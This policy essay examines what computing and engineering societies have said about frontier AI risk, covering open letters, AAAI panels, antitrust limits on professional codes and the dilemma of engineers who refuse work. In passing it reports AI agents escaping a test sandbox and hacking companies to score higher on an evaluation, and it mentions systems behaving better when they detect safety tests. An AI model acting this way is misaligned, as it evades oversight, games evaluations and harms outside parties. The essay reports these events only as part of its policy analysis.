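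The principle on deployment matters most for frontier models. It would bar a high-risk system from operating without adequate safeguards, a human in the loop, and a clear consensus among those affected that its benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Read literally, this would stop a company from releasing a model that had failed a bioweapons test, because everyone who could die in an epidemic is affected and they have reached no such consensus. But the ACM did not say who would establish the consensus or how, so a manager could consult a few customers and claim to have met the requirement.

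The ACM also publishes TechBriefs, a series of short bulletins for policy-makers. In 2021 the ACM described their main goal as "to inform rather than advocate for specific policies". Its 2026 briefs cover buying or building language models, AI-assisted coding, and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The first two mainly concern organisations that use AI, while agentic AI is closer to the problem of controlling frontier models. A brief that only informs can explain to legislators how an agent might go wrong, but they also have to decide whether to forbid its release, and an engineering society's recommendation would be useful for that decision.

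### IEEE-USA's requests

IEEE-USA is more willing to ask for laws. Its *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which its board adopted in November 2023, calls for legislation that holds designers, developers and deployers accountable for harm and prevents them from gaining immunity. It also recommends that organisations audit the effects of automated decision systems, and that courts be able to order the disclosure of proprietary information about an AI system in lawsuits, with protection for trade secrets. If a frontier model harmed people, a court could use such a rule to obtain the results of tests the model had failed.

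Two of IEEE-USA's less prominent requests are especially relevant to frontier AI. It asks the government to clarify when outsiders may lawfully reverse engineer, modify and evaluate a company's system. It also asks for ways to identify features of AI systems that could cause tests to mislead decision-makers about the risk of deployment, such as a tendency to behave better when the system detects a safety test. The second request was far-sighted for 2023, and a regulator could adopt it today with little change.

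The IEEE-USA position does not mention human extinction or AI systems escaping control, and the gravest harm it lists is "even the loss of life". IEEE-USA also favours more investment in AI to keep the United States competitive, which would tend to speed up development. It has a stake in some of its advice. It wants the government to require that AI standards come from a market-driven process with openness, consensus, balance and a right of appeal, which closely describes how the IEEE writes standards.

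IEEE-USA's *Priority Issues* (2025) has a similar emphasis. It supports effective federal regulation, privacy, American leadership in AI, and efforts to help people tell real capabilities from hype. It also calls for more visas for foreign engineers and support for small technology firms. IEEE-USA promotes its members' careers as well as the public good, and some members could lose their jobs if frontier AI development slowed. NSPE's licensing proposal is more specific about whom it would bind.

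### Two AAAI panels, sixteen years apart

AAAI has asked two panels of leading researchers about the future of AI. The first, the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, worked in 2008 and 2009. According to AAAI, the panel's tasks included responding to concerns that people might lose control of computer-based intelligences and considering policies that might constrain autonomous systems.

The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of modifying genetic material. Its chairs chose the site partly for that association, but they noted that the biologists had met during a moratorium on some of their research, while AI researchers openly described their field's progress as somewhat disappointing.

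Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report "overall skepticism" about large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and directing attention to shorter-term problems. Panellists still wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. They also warned that criminals and hostile governments might one day use AI in malware. They recommended working on defences before there was evidence of such attacks, but for loss of control they mostly recommended reassurance.

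The second panel published its report, AAAI (2025), in March 2025. The report covers 17 topics, and its chapter on ethics and safety, led by Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, treats loss of control as a serious problem. The chapter sets out the argument that people find it hard to specify objectives correctly, so a highly capable system could pursue the wrong ones and resist attempts to stop it. It also states that building AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be morally wrong. Seven researchers served on both panels, including both chairs of the first, so new membership does not fully explain the change in emphasis.

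Conitzer and Russell ask what might be early warning signs that AI systems are escaping human control. One such sign came sixteen months later, in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

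The 2025 report is the strongest treatment of catastrophic risk that any of the four societies has sponsored, but it is not a policy position. It presents its findings as the panel members' opinions, and its ethics chapter ends with research questions rather than requests to a government or a company. The members' affiliations include IBM, Microsoft and Sony but none of the leading frontier developers, although two outside contributors worked at Google. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presents a follow-up from December 2025, a video discussion of AGI among Russell, Eric Horvitz and Holger Hoos.

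The survey also suggests why AAAI might struggle to go further. Respondents most often chose misinformation (75 per cent), privacy (59 per cent) and responsibility (49 per cent) as ethical challenges. About 61 per cent favoured regulation to make AI safer, and 56 per cent wanted researchers on near-term and long-term risks to coordinate better. This is enough agreement for AAAI to issue a statement on testing or accountability, but perhaps not one on extinction.

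### Extinction, and the replies to it

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the most cited researchers in the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement proposed no law or limit, which helps explain why so many people who disagreed about policy signed it.

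In July 2023, BCS organised what amounted to a reply, an open letter with more than 1,300 signatures. The letter said that AI was not an existential threat to humanity and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about it. It also asked Britain to lead in professional and technical standards for AI. That request was reasonable, and BCS has an interest in it because it awards professional titles. But BCS could have asked for standards without denying the worst risk, and the denial made it harder for the society to argue later that frontier developers need special rules.

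The executive committee of FAccT, an ACM conference on fairness and accountability, and more than 250 members of its community took a third view that year. They welcomed calls to develop AI in the public interest, but asked policy-makers to use existing research on harms such as biased algorithms and misinformation. Their statement carried the conference's name, not the ACM's. At least one Google DeepMind researcher signed both this statement and the July 2026 letter on pacing AI, so the community was not divided into two entirely separate camps over frontier risks.

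In October 2025, a statement signed by Hinton and others made a much stronger demand. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). As with the ACM's principle on deployment, someone would have to determine when that consensus exists.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

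On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the escape of its agents, employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

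The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list, lists 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. About a quarter, 267 people, signed anonymously. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

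No professional society signed the AI researchers' call for new tools that can slow automated model development. All the original signatories worked at companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). A society that agreed with them would have had to publish its own endorsement, and it is unclear whether any did.

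| Statement | Catastrophic risk | Pace of development | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM principles, 2023 | Only as part of "high-risk" systems | Not addressed | Safeguards and consensus before use |
| IEEE-USA position, 2023 | Loss of life, but not extinction | More investment | Liability, audits and standards |
| BCS letter, 2023 | Denies an existential threat | Not addressed | Professional and technical standards |
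| AAAI panel report, 2025 | Discusses extinction and loss of control | A survey question about a pause | More research across disciplines |
| Extinction-risk statement, 2023 | Its whole subject | Not addressed | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | The reason for the ban | Prohibition until conditions are met | A ban on superintelligence |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Not in its main request | Its whole subject | Tools for slowing development |

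None of these statements contains a demand addressed to a named developer. A government can act on a general request, but an engineer can't use one to tell whether her company is meeting her profession's expectations.

### How to recognise influence

Societies can easily count the letters they send and the hearings they attend, but these figures measure effort rather than influence. To show that its statement changed a law, a society would need to have made its request before legislators settled on a text. The law should also contain a distinctive provision that the society requested and few others did. An official record crediting the society would help, and the best evidence would be an earlier draft that took the opposite position. For a company's policy, the equivalent would be a safety framework that cites the society and commits the company to something demanding that it was not already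 doing.

IEEE-USA asked for audits in 2023, three years before Illinois passed its audit law, but without a bill file or a legislator who credits IEEE-USA, this is very weak evidence that it influenced the law. Many other groups had also asked for audits. IEEE-USA's request concerned the impact of automated decision systems on the people they affect, whereas the Illinois law is aimed at the developers of frontier models.

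Other records show that people have used a society's statement, but not what it achieved. For example, the Maryland legislature's documents include an IEEE-USA statement on internet platforms. IEEE-USA also places engineers as fellows in Congress and the State Department. A fellow who helps draft a bill may have more influence than a published position, but that influence would rarely be visible in the finished law.

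AAAI's first panel had the most traceable influence. Horvitz, who commissioned it as AAAI's president, writes in Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the study grew out of that panel. The study still publishes a report every five years, and AIhub carried news of the latest in November 2026. This influence is on research about AI rather than on how companies build it. None of the four societies' statements appears to have had a similarly traceable influence on a statute or a frontier developer's safety policy.

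The staff letter drew a quicker response, though the causes of that response are hard to separate. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI said the world may at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools. But OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer had signed the letter, so the company may have been stating a view its leaders already held. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the Hugging Face breach, one of the July hacks, the first he had felt "viscerally". Axios reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause its own training for a time. This frightening incident may have influenced OpenAI more than the letter or any earlier advice did.

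### What staff can do that a society cannot

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" include people who train the models, test them and decide when to release them. A manager cannot easily dismiss them as outsiders who do not understand the technology. Their employers also need them, and managers at one company with 533 signatories have reason to think that many staff might object to a reckless launch, even though the letter does not threaten this. A professional society's statement, by contrast, comes from a committee whose members may never have worked on a frontier model, and it does not show how many people at any company agree.

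The weakness of the staff letter is that the people who wrote it have a stake in the outcome. Many own shares in their employers, which could gain from rules that hold back smaller rivals. Chatbot subscribers also sued four AI companies in September 2026 over their leaders' support for a slowdown. Signing the letter commits nobody to anything at work, so an engineer could sign it and help release an unsafe model a week later without breaking her word.

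A society is better placed to do the slow work that follows an open letter. The signatories asked for technical and governance tools but left others to design them. Somebody has to define what to measure in a slowdown, comment on draft rules, and comment again when the agency revises them two years later. IEEE-USA's 2023 position is far more detailed than any of the open letters, and a legislator could turn several of its requests into clauses of a bill. A society also has members who don't work for frontier developers and can question what those companies propose.

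Societies could also find out what the profession thinks. Open letters can't show this because only people who agree sign them. AAAI's 2025 survey was a start, but a better one would sample researchers at random, report the answers of staff at frontier AI companies separately and repeat the same questions every year. Societies could ask whether a company should release a model whose safeguards stop most dangerous requests but not all, and what evidence would change the respondent's mind. The results would help define the "scientific consensus" in the 2025 call for a ban. An engineer could also use them to show her manager how many of her peers would hold back a model like the one they are about to release.

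## How competition law limits what a society can forbid

A society takes little legal risk by publishing a survey of how many engineers would hold back a dangerous model, but more by ordering its members to do so. American competition (antitrust) law limits what competitors may agree among themselves, and courts have applied it to professional codes, standards committees and joint refusals to work. This risk adds to the legal worries that already made the ACM reluctant to name offenders and led the IEEE to close its hotline.

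### When a rule counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. It applies only to joint conduct, so a company can decide by itself to delay a model, but two rivals who agree to delay theirs may break the law. A society's rule can count as such an agreement if its members compete for the same clients and have all promised to follow it. The learned professions have no general exemption. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that a bar association's minimum fees for lawyers violated the Act.

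The argument is harder to make against a computing society, because an engineer at a frontier developer is an employee and doesn't sell models herself. Someone suing the ACM would have to show that its rule coordinated the companies, which would be easier if the companies' managers belonged to the ACM and applied the rule at work. A rule that covers few of the people who make release decisions may have no effect on competition. But a norm has to cover many of them to bind, and that coverage raises the legal risk.

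Courts ban some agreements outright, or "per se", because they so plainly harm competition. Price-fixing is the standard example, and it is illegal even if the prices were reasonable or the defendants had little power over the market. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". They examine the industry, the history of the restriction and the reasons for it, but only to decide whether it promotes or suppresses competition. Under either approach, courts will not consider whether competition itself serves the public.

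### Safety and good motives as defences

NSPE, the engineers' society that now wants licences for people who build AI, lost a competition case over its code of ethics, which banned competitive bidding from 1964. Under the ban, a client had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before the two could discuss a fee. The government sued in 1972. NSPE argued that price competition would push engineers towards the cheapest possible work and endanger the public.

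The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978) without deciding whether bidding made engineering less safe. The justices accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective products, but said Congress had assumed in the Sherman Act that competition generally improves safety as well as price, and a profession could not impose the opposite view on a whole market. An exception for dangerous products would cover cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts, and leave little of the Act. An industry that believes it needs an exemption has to ask Congress for one, and Congress had already exempted farm cooperatives and insurers.

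NSPE deleted its ban on competitive bidding from its code. The court order also barred the society from issuing any policy statement or guideline that even implied such bidding was unethical, so it could not reissue the rule as advice.

The ruling left professions some room. The justices said that ethical norms can promote competition, and that NSPE could propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. They also noted that courts had upheld some safety-related marketing limits, provided these did not harm competition. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, thought the ban far too broad but wanted to leave open whether other benefits could ever justify a profession's rule. Lower courts have sometimes considered such arguments. *Professional Association Permitted to Raise Public Welfare Justification* (1982) discusses a group boycott case against the American Medical Association,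 which had considered it unethical for doctors to work with chiropractors. The court let the association argue that it was protecting patients, but the association eventually lost.

In 1983, a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., had an even more sympathetic cause. About 100 of them did most of the court-appointed work for defendants who could not afford a lawyer, and the city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. They agreed to take no new cases from 6 September until the city paid more, and about 90 per cent of them stopped taking cases. Within ten days, officials feared that the criminal justice system would collapse, and the city raised the rate to $35. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, then brought a complaint.

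In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court considered lawyers for poor defendants who had together refused work until their pay rose. The Court assumed that the old rates were unreasonably low and that the increase had improved the defence of poor people. It still held the refusal illegal per se, because competitors who jointly withhold a service to raise its price are fixing that price. The Court contrasted the refusal with a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi, whose participants wanted equal treatment and no special economic advantage. The lawyers' publicity and lobbying were lawful.

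### Standards committees and licensing boards

A society can also be liable for what one volunteer does in its name. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a boiler safety code that 46 states had adopted. The code required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a newer competitor, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a time delay. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

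A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay was acceptable. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. A staff member signed it and sent it on ASME's stationery without checking it. The reply in effect declared Hydrolevel's device unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying the device. ASME later wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but Hydrolevel kept meeting resistance from buyers and eventually sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

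In *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable because Hardin had appeared to speak with its authority. It did not matter that ASME was a non-profit, or whether it had approved his conduct or gained from it. The Court reasoned that only ASME could supervise all its committees, and that the threat of damages would give it a reason to do so. The dissenters objected that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed it to potentially crippling liability. The case later settled for $4.75 million.

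Damages can be crippling because a successful private plaintiff recovers three times its loss. If a society's unlawful rule cost a million chatbot subscribers $10 each, for example, the award would be $30 million, about a third of the ACM's revenue in the year to June 2024. Congress reduced this danger for standards work in 2004. Courts must now judge an organisation's work on developing standards by its effects, and an organisation that has notified the government of its activities pays only the actual loss. The companies and individuals who take part do not get the same protection.

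An IEEE committee on tests for dangerous capabilities could repeat ASME's mistake if an employee of one developer answered a question about a rival's model. The IEEE's balanced ballots would not prevent this, because members don't vote on letters that answer questions. The justices left open how they would treat a good-faith interpretation with reasonable support on safety grounds. A society that answers engineers' questions about releases should therefore have people without ties to any developer review each answer, and should keep the answers general.

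State power does not necessarily protect a profession's rule-makers from competition law either. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board had to be practising dentists, elected by other dentists. When people without dental licences began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, dentists complained, mostly about the low prices. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling these competitors to stop, often warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime, and the competitors left the market. The FTC found the board liable under both a full analysis and a "quick look", a shortened review for restrictions whose harm is fairly obvious. It also rejected the board's safety argument, citing evidence that the cheaper service was safe.

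The board claimed the immunity that states have from antitrust law. The U.S. Supreme Court denied the claim in *N.C. State Bd. of Dental Examiners v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2015), reasoning that practitioners may confuse their own interests with the state's. A board that practitioners control is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to change or veto them, and not work in the same market. According to the ABA Journal's *SCOTUS smiles on nondentist teeth whiteners, allows antitrust action against dentistry board*, Justice Kennedy wrote that the ruling was consistent with professions developing their own ethical rules.

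An AI licensing board dominated by frontier developers' engineers would need this kind of supervision before it set a safety threshold for releases. The ACM and the IEEE are private bodies, so they would have no state immunity for rules they adopted on their own.

### Four rules a society might adopt

| Rule for members | Likely effect on competition | Most relevant case | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
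| Report serious danger to an authority | Very little | None close | Low |
| Never sign a false safety claim | Helps buyers compare products | Professional Engineers, on deceptive bids | Low |
| Refuse work on a model that failed a test | May delay a product | Trial Lawyers | Disputed |
| Keep training below a set pace | Limits what companies produce | Professional Engineers and Trial Lawyers | High |

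A duty to report danger is the safest rule under competition law, because companies remain free to build and sell what they like. It could still cause legal trouble if the reports went to a committee that included rivals' staff, who would then learn about test results and launch dates. Sending the reports to a public authority avoids this.

A ban on signing false safety claims is nearly as safe legally, since the U.S. Supreme Court accepted deception as a proper subject for a code of ethics, but stretching the ban is risky. The California Dental Association's code prohibited false and misleading advertising, but the FTC found that in practice it also blocked advertisements that offered broad discounts or made claims about quality. In 1999 the Supreme Court split five to four over how closely judges had to examine these limits, and sent the case back for a fuller review. A computing society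 should forbid claims that the signer knows to be false or has no evidence for, but not every claim that one model is safer than another, because developers ought to compete on safety.

Lawyers would disagree most about a duty to refuse work on a failed model. A plaintiff would compare the engineers to the Washington lawyers, who also withheld their labour together until someone met their terms. The society could reply that its members want no extra pay, work as employees and would still help to build every model that passes. It might also cite the labour exemption, which protects some joint action by workers over their employment, but this would be hard to apply to a society that is not a union and has managers among its members. The engineers' shares could also count against them if staff at one company stood to gain from a delay at another. The society seems to have the better case, because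 the duty is not aimed at raising anyone's price, but defending it in court could be expensive.

A right to refuse work would carry much less legal risk than a duty to refuse it. The ACM's Code already leaves this decision to each professional's judgment, and someone who decides alone has not entered into an agreement. A threat of expulsion would make a duty more effective, but it would also be good evidence of an agreement. A society could keep the duty by tying it to a threshold set by law, so that members refuse only work on releases that the state has already forbidden.

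A society should not adopt a cap on the pace of training on its own. The cap would restrict what companies produce, and its main justification would be that competition between them is dangerous, an argument the Supreme Court rejected in 1978. Some lawyers would want a full review of the cap's effects, especially if it were a short pause to finish a particular test. The government has challenged an agreement about the pace of technology before, when the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers in 1969 for agreeing to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers settled without a trial. A society may still campaign for a legal cap, because the law protects attempts to influence legislation even when the aim is to restrain trade.

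### The September lawsuit and the exemption debate

A court may soon have to apply these principles to frontier developers. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed national class of subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on a slowdown. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day.

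The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they trace the coordination to the July staff letter, which mentioned the competitive pressure on companies not to slow down alone. If a society brings together staff from several developers, lawyers will probably read its minutes in the same way. The letter asked the government to act, so the law probably protects signing it, but a court could still admit it as evidence of the companies' intent.

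The plaintiffs may struggle most to prove that an agreement existed. Leaders who publicly endorse the same idea have not necessarily promised one another anything, and American courts require more than similar behaviour as proof of an agreement. They would also have to show that an agreement harmed subscribers. The court appears not to have ruled on the plaintiffs' claims as of early December 2026.

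Amodei had anticipated this problem, and in his essay he asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. He is probably right about much of the work, such as comparing test methods or warning a rival about a dangerous flaw. A joint promise to delay launches is much riskier legally, and a waiver that covered only conversations would not make it lawful.

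The best argument for an exemption is that each developer fears losing its lead if it slows down alone, and an agreement could remove that fear. But the largest companies might use the exemption to hold back smaller rivals or avoid improving their products. The plaintiffs in the September suit do not object to the companies asking for an exemption. Fortune reports, though, that President Trump has rejected the industry leaders' calls for regulation, which makes federal help less likely.

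A computing society could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before adopting a duty to refuse work. The letter would state that the department does not intend to challenge the policy, and the IEEE has obtained one for its rules on patents in standards. Such a letter would not stop subscribers from suing, but an exemption passed by Congress could. In 2015, Congress protected companies from private suits for sharing information about cyberattacks. That law did not permit them to fix prices or divide up markets, which makes it a reasonable model for sharing warnings about AI.

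### Britain and the European Union

European law directly covers decisions by associations of businesses, so a claimant need not prove a separate agreement among the members. A society of salaried engineers could argue that it is not such an association, because employees do not normally count as businesses. European law is also more open to justifications. A restriction can be lawful if it brings benefits that consumers share, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

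In 2002 the EU's highest court upheld a Dutch ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the bar could reasonably consider the ban necessary for the proper practice of law. In 2023 the court ruled that this reasoning cannot justify a rule whose object is to restrict competition. A court might well treat a cap on AI training as such a rule.

British law, which would apply to a rule made by BCS, has a similar prohibition and similar grounds for exemption. In 2023 Britain's competition authority published guidance that gives companies more room to cooperate on climate change. The authority could publish comparable guidance on AI safety without waiting for Parliament.

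## Why frontier developers have felt little effect

Competition law allows societies to require members to be honest and to report dangers. The ACM and the IEEE have required both for decades, with little visible effect on frontier developers, so legal risk cannot be the main explanation. Six other explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once. Their predictions differ, so they can be tested on other professions.

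| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Membership is optional | A rule that everyone in the occupation must accept would change what employers do |
| Employers decide what is released | Even a universal rule fails if the employer can go ahead without the people who obey it |
| Nobody is the client | Professions with a patient or client constrain their members better |
| Members disagree about the danger | Rules work where professionals broadly agree |
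| Societies depend on industry goodwill | A society softens its rules to suit a powerful employer |
| Revision is slow | Professions that update their rules quickly have more influence |

The last explanation already looks weak. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines count speed as an advantage of professional codes, because a profession can amend its code faster than a legislature can act. But California, New York and Illinois all enacted safety laws for frontier developers in 2025 and 2026, while the ACM seems to have left its 2018 Code unchanged. Nothing in the ACM's structure requires it to move more slowly than those legislatures.

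No society has stated what a developer should do after a model fails a bioweapons test. Disagreement among members does not explain this omission, though it may explain why AAAI has not demanded a pause in research.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

The "no client" explanation is part of a larger argument by Mittelstadt, who finds four differences between AI development and medicine. Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health, and they have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests before their own. Hospitals have budgets to meet, but regulation limits how far they can put them ahead of patients. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders.

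Medicine also has a longer history of learning from its own disasters. The Nuremberg Code followed the Nazis' experiments on prisoners, and American rules on research followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left men with syphilis untreated for decades. Third, hospital doctors seldom reason from "do no harm", because committees, local policies and earlier cases have already turned the principle into instructions. Finally, medicine has courts and licensing boards to enforce its standards. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations enforced them and built them into their culture.

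In *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics*, Véliz finds the analogy between medicine and digital technology "quite close". Until the 1970s, doctors largely decided for themselves what doing no harm meant, and almost no hospital had an ethics committee. Scandals and new machines, such as the ventilator, changed that within a few decades. Technology companies could catch up in the same way, and Véliz wants each of them to have an ethics committee whose members cannot lose their jobs over their advice and who can block grossly unethical projects.

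This reply is good on history and method but weaker on enforcement. Véliz argues that codes can have real consequences without being legally binding, but her example is a doctor who loses his licence for a sexual relationship with a patient, a penalty that comes from the state. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* asks "on whom" anyone could impose standards when programmers need no licence.

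*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) disputes the claim that AI developers have no client. It argues that a fiduciary duty can arise from the facts of a relationship, when one side has discretion over the other's interests and has encouraged the other to rely on it. On this view, developers of AI assistants owe such duties to their users. That could matter a great deal for privacy or manipulation, but in the case of a bioweapon, the duty would be owed to the user who poses the threat by asking for help with a pathogen, and not to the victims, who may never have used the assistant.

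Public health is a closer model, since its officials protect whole populations. In *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, Nyrup (2021) turns to it for digital health after reviewing criticisms of principles borrowed from clinical medicine, including that they give little guidance on trade-offs. Civil engineers also protect people who did not hire them, such as the drivers who cross a bridge. Their duty to the public is binding where the law requires an engineer's seal. A norm is therefore harder to formulate when the people it protects are not clients, but it can still be binding.

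### When one refusal brings a replacement

An engineer may accept her society's code and believe that a release is dangerous, but still see no point in refusing to work on it. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes a company whose hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Correcting the bias would make the tool perform worse, and management threatens to replace the developers when they complain. The example generalises from the experiences of developers who approached the three researchers at conferences, often to ask whether they should risk their jobs.

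Strümke and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but each individual would lose so much by doing so that they hold back. If all the developers refused, the company would have to fix the tool, but a developer who refuses alone loses her job and the company hires someone else.

Refusals stop work on a frontier model only when they leave the developer with fewer qualified people than it needs. Suppose that 200 people are qualified, the developer needs 40, and 60 belong to a society that tells its members to refuse. If every member obeys, 140 people are left, more than three times as many as the developer needs. More than 160 people would have to refuse to stop the work.

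| Qualified | Needed | Refusing | Left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 60 | 140 | Work continues |
| 200 | 40 | 161 | 39 | One person short |
| 90 | 40 | 60 | 30 | Ten people short |
| 90 | 10 | 60 | 30 | Work continues |

Higher coverage can stop the project, as the second row shows, but only if it exceeds 80 per cent and nearly all members obey. If all 200 qualified people belonged to the society and a quarter ignored the rule, the company would still have 50 people to choose from. A smaller pool of qualified people helps more, since the same 60 members could halt the work if only 90 people were qualified.

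Automation removes that advantage. In the last row, AI agents do most of the work, so the company needs only ten people and can easily find them. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) makes a related point about professional credentials, which certify a kind of human judgement that AI is making less scarce. A society that hopes to gain influence through its members' rare skills may have little time left to do so.

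The arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that people are interchangeable and can be replaced instantly. A developer that lost 60 experienced researchers in a week would probably have to postpone its launch, and a two-month delay might be long enough to repair the safeguards. But getting 60 people to act together is hard. The first to refuse suffers the full personal consequences and achieves nothing unless many others follow, so each has a reason to wait. A society could collect pledges that take effect only once enough people have signed, though a joint refusal might then face a challenge under competition law.

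Strümke and colleagues propose a mandatory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI. Their model is medicine, where they argue that professional codes let doctors refuse unethical work without fear. If all developers had accepted the same code, an employer would gain nothing by threatening to replace one who refused such work. They also expect the licence to protect companies that refuse unethical work from losing out to rivals, because no company could find staff to do it. That would require the code to cover every country where a rival could hire, and they concede that professional codes may have less effect than they believe.

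### Anaesthesiologists and executions

Most American executions use lethal injection, which resembles the start of a surgical operation. The American Medical Association (AMA) has forbidden doctors to take part since 1980, and its ban also covers advising the people who give the injection. Alper (2009), in *The Role of State Medical Boards in Regulating Physician Participation in Executions*, found that doctors played a forbidden role in almost every state that executed people. Only about a fifth of American doctors belonged to the AMA, and no state medical board had ever disciplined a doctor for taking part.

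One medical board, North Carolina's, warned in 2007 that doctors who took an active part in executions risked discipline. The state's prison department sued, because state law required a doctor to be present. The AMA filed a brief supporting the board, according to American Medical News (2010), but the state's supreme court ruled for the department in 2009. It reasoned that the legislature had created the board, so the board could not punish what the legislature had ordered. Courts in Georgia and California had also refused to make licensing authorities act. Other states passed laws that protect participating doctors from discipline or conceal their names. At least eight declared that lethal injection is not the practice of medicine.

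The American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body that certifies specialists, then adopted its own rule, which since 15 February 2010 has allowed it to revoke the certificate of any anaesthesiologist who takes part in an execution by lethal injection. Its *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014) explains that the board takes no position on the death penalty itself, but believes doctors should not have to violate medical ethics even when the act is legal. The board appears never to have announced a revocation on this ground.

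Not all anaesthesiologists who shared the board's view of executions wanted to enforce it. Missourinet's *MO anesthesiologist calls national board's ban on lethal injection vindictive* (2010) reports that the president of Missouri's society of anaesthesiologists agreed that his colleagues should stay away but objected to punishing someone for a legal procedure. Two ethicists writing in the Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal, similarly accepted that a voluntary society may censure or dismiss a member but thought that taking away certification went too far. The duty to patients did not settle whether doctors should take part, either. A doctor who assisted at executions in Georgia told an interviewer that he did not want to abandon prisoners in their last moments, and compared them to patients dying of cancer.

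California came closest to a successful refusal. In February 2006 a federal judge told the state either to change its drugs or to have medical experts confirm that the prisoner, Michael Morales, was unconscious before he received the painful ones. The state hired two anaesthesiologists, but they withdrew hours before the execution after learning they might have to assist directly, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty Years Since the Last Scheduled Execution in California*. The judge then required a medical professional to give the injection. Prison officials called off the execution because they could find no doctor, nurse or other licensed person willing to do it, according to the Associated Press' *California delays execution* (2006). California has not scheduled an execution since, though a later ruling against its procedure and the governor's 2019 moratorium also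 contributed to the halt.

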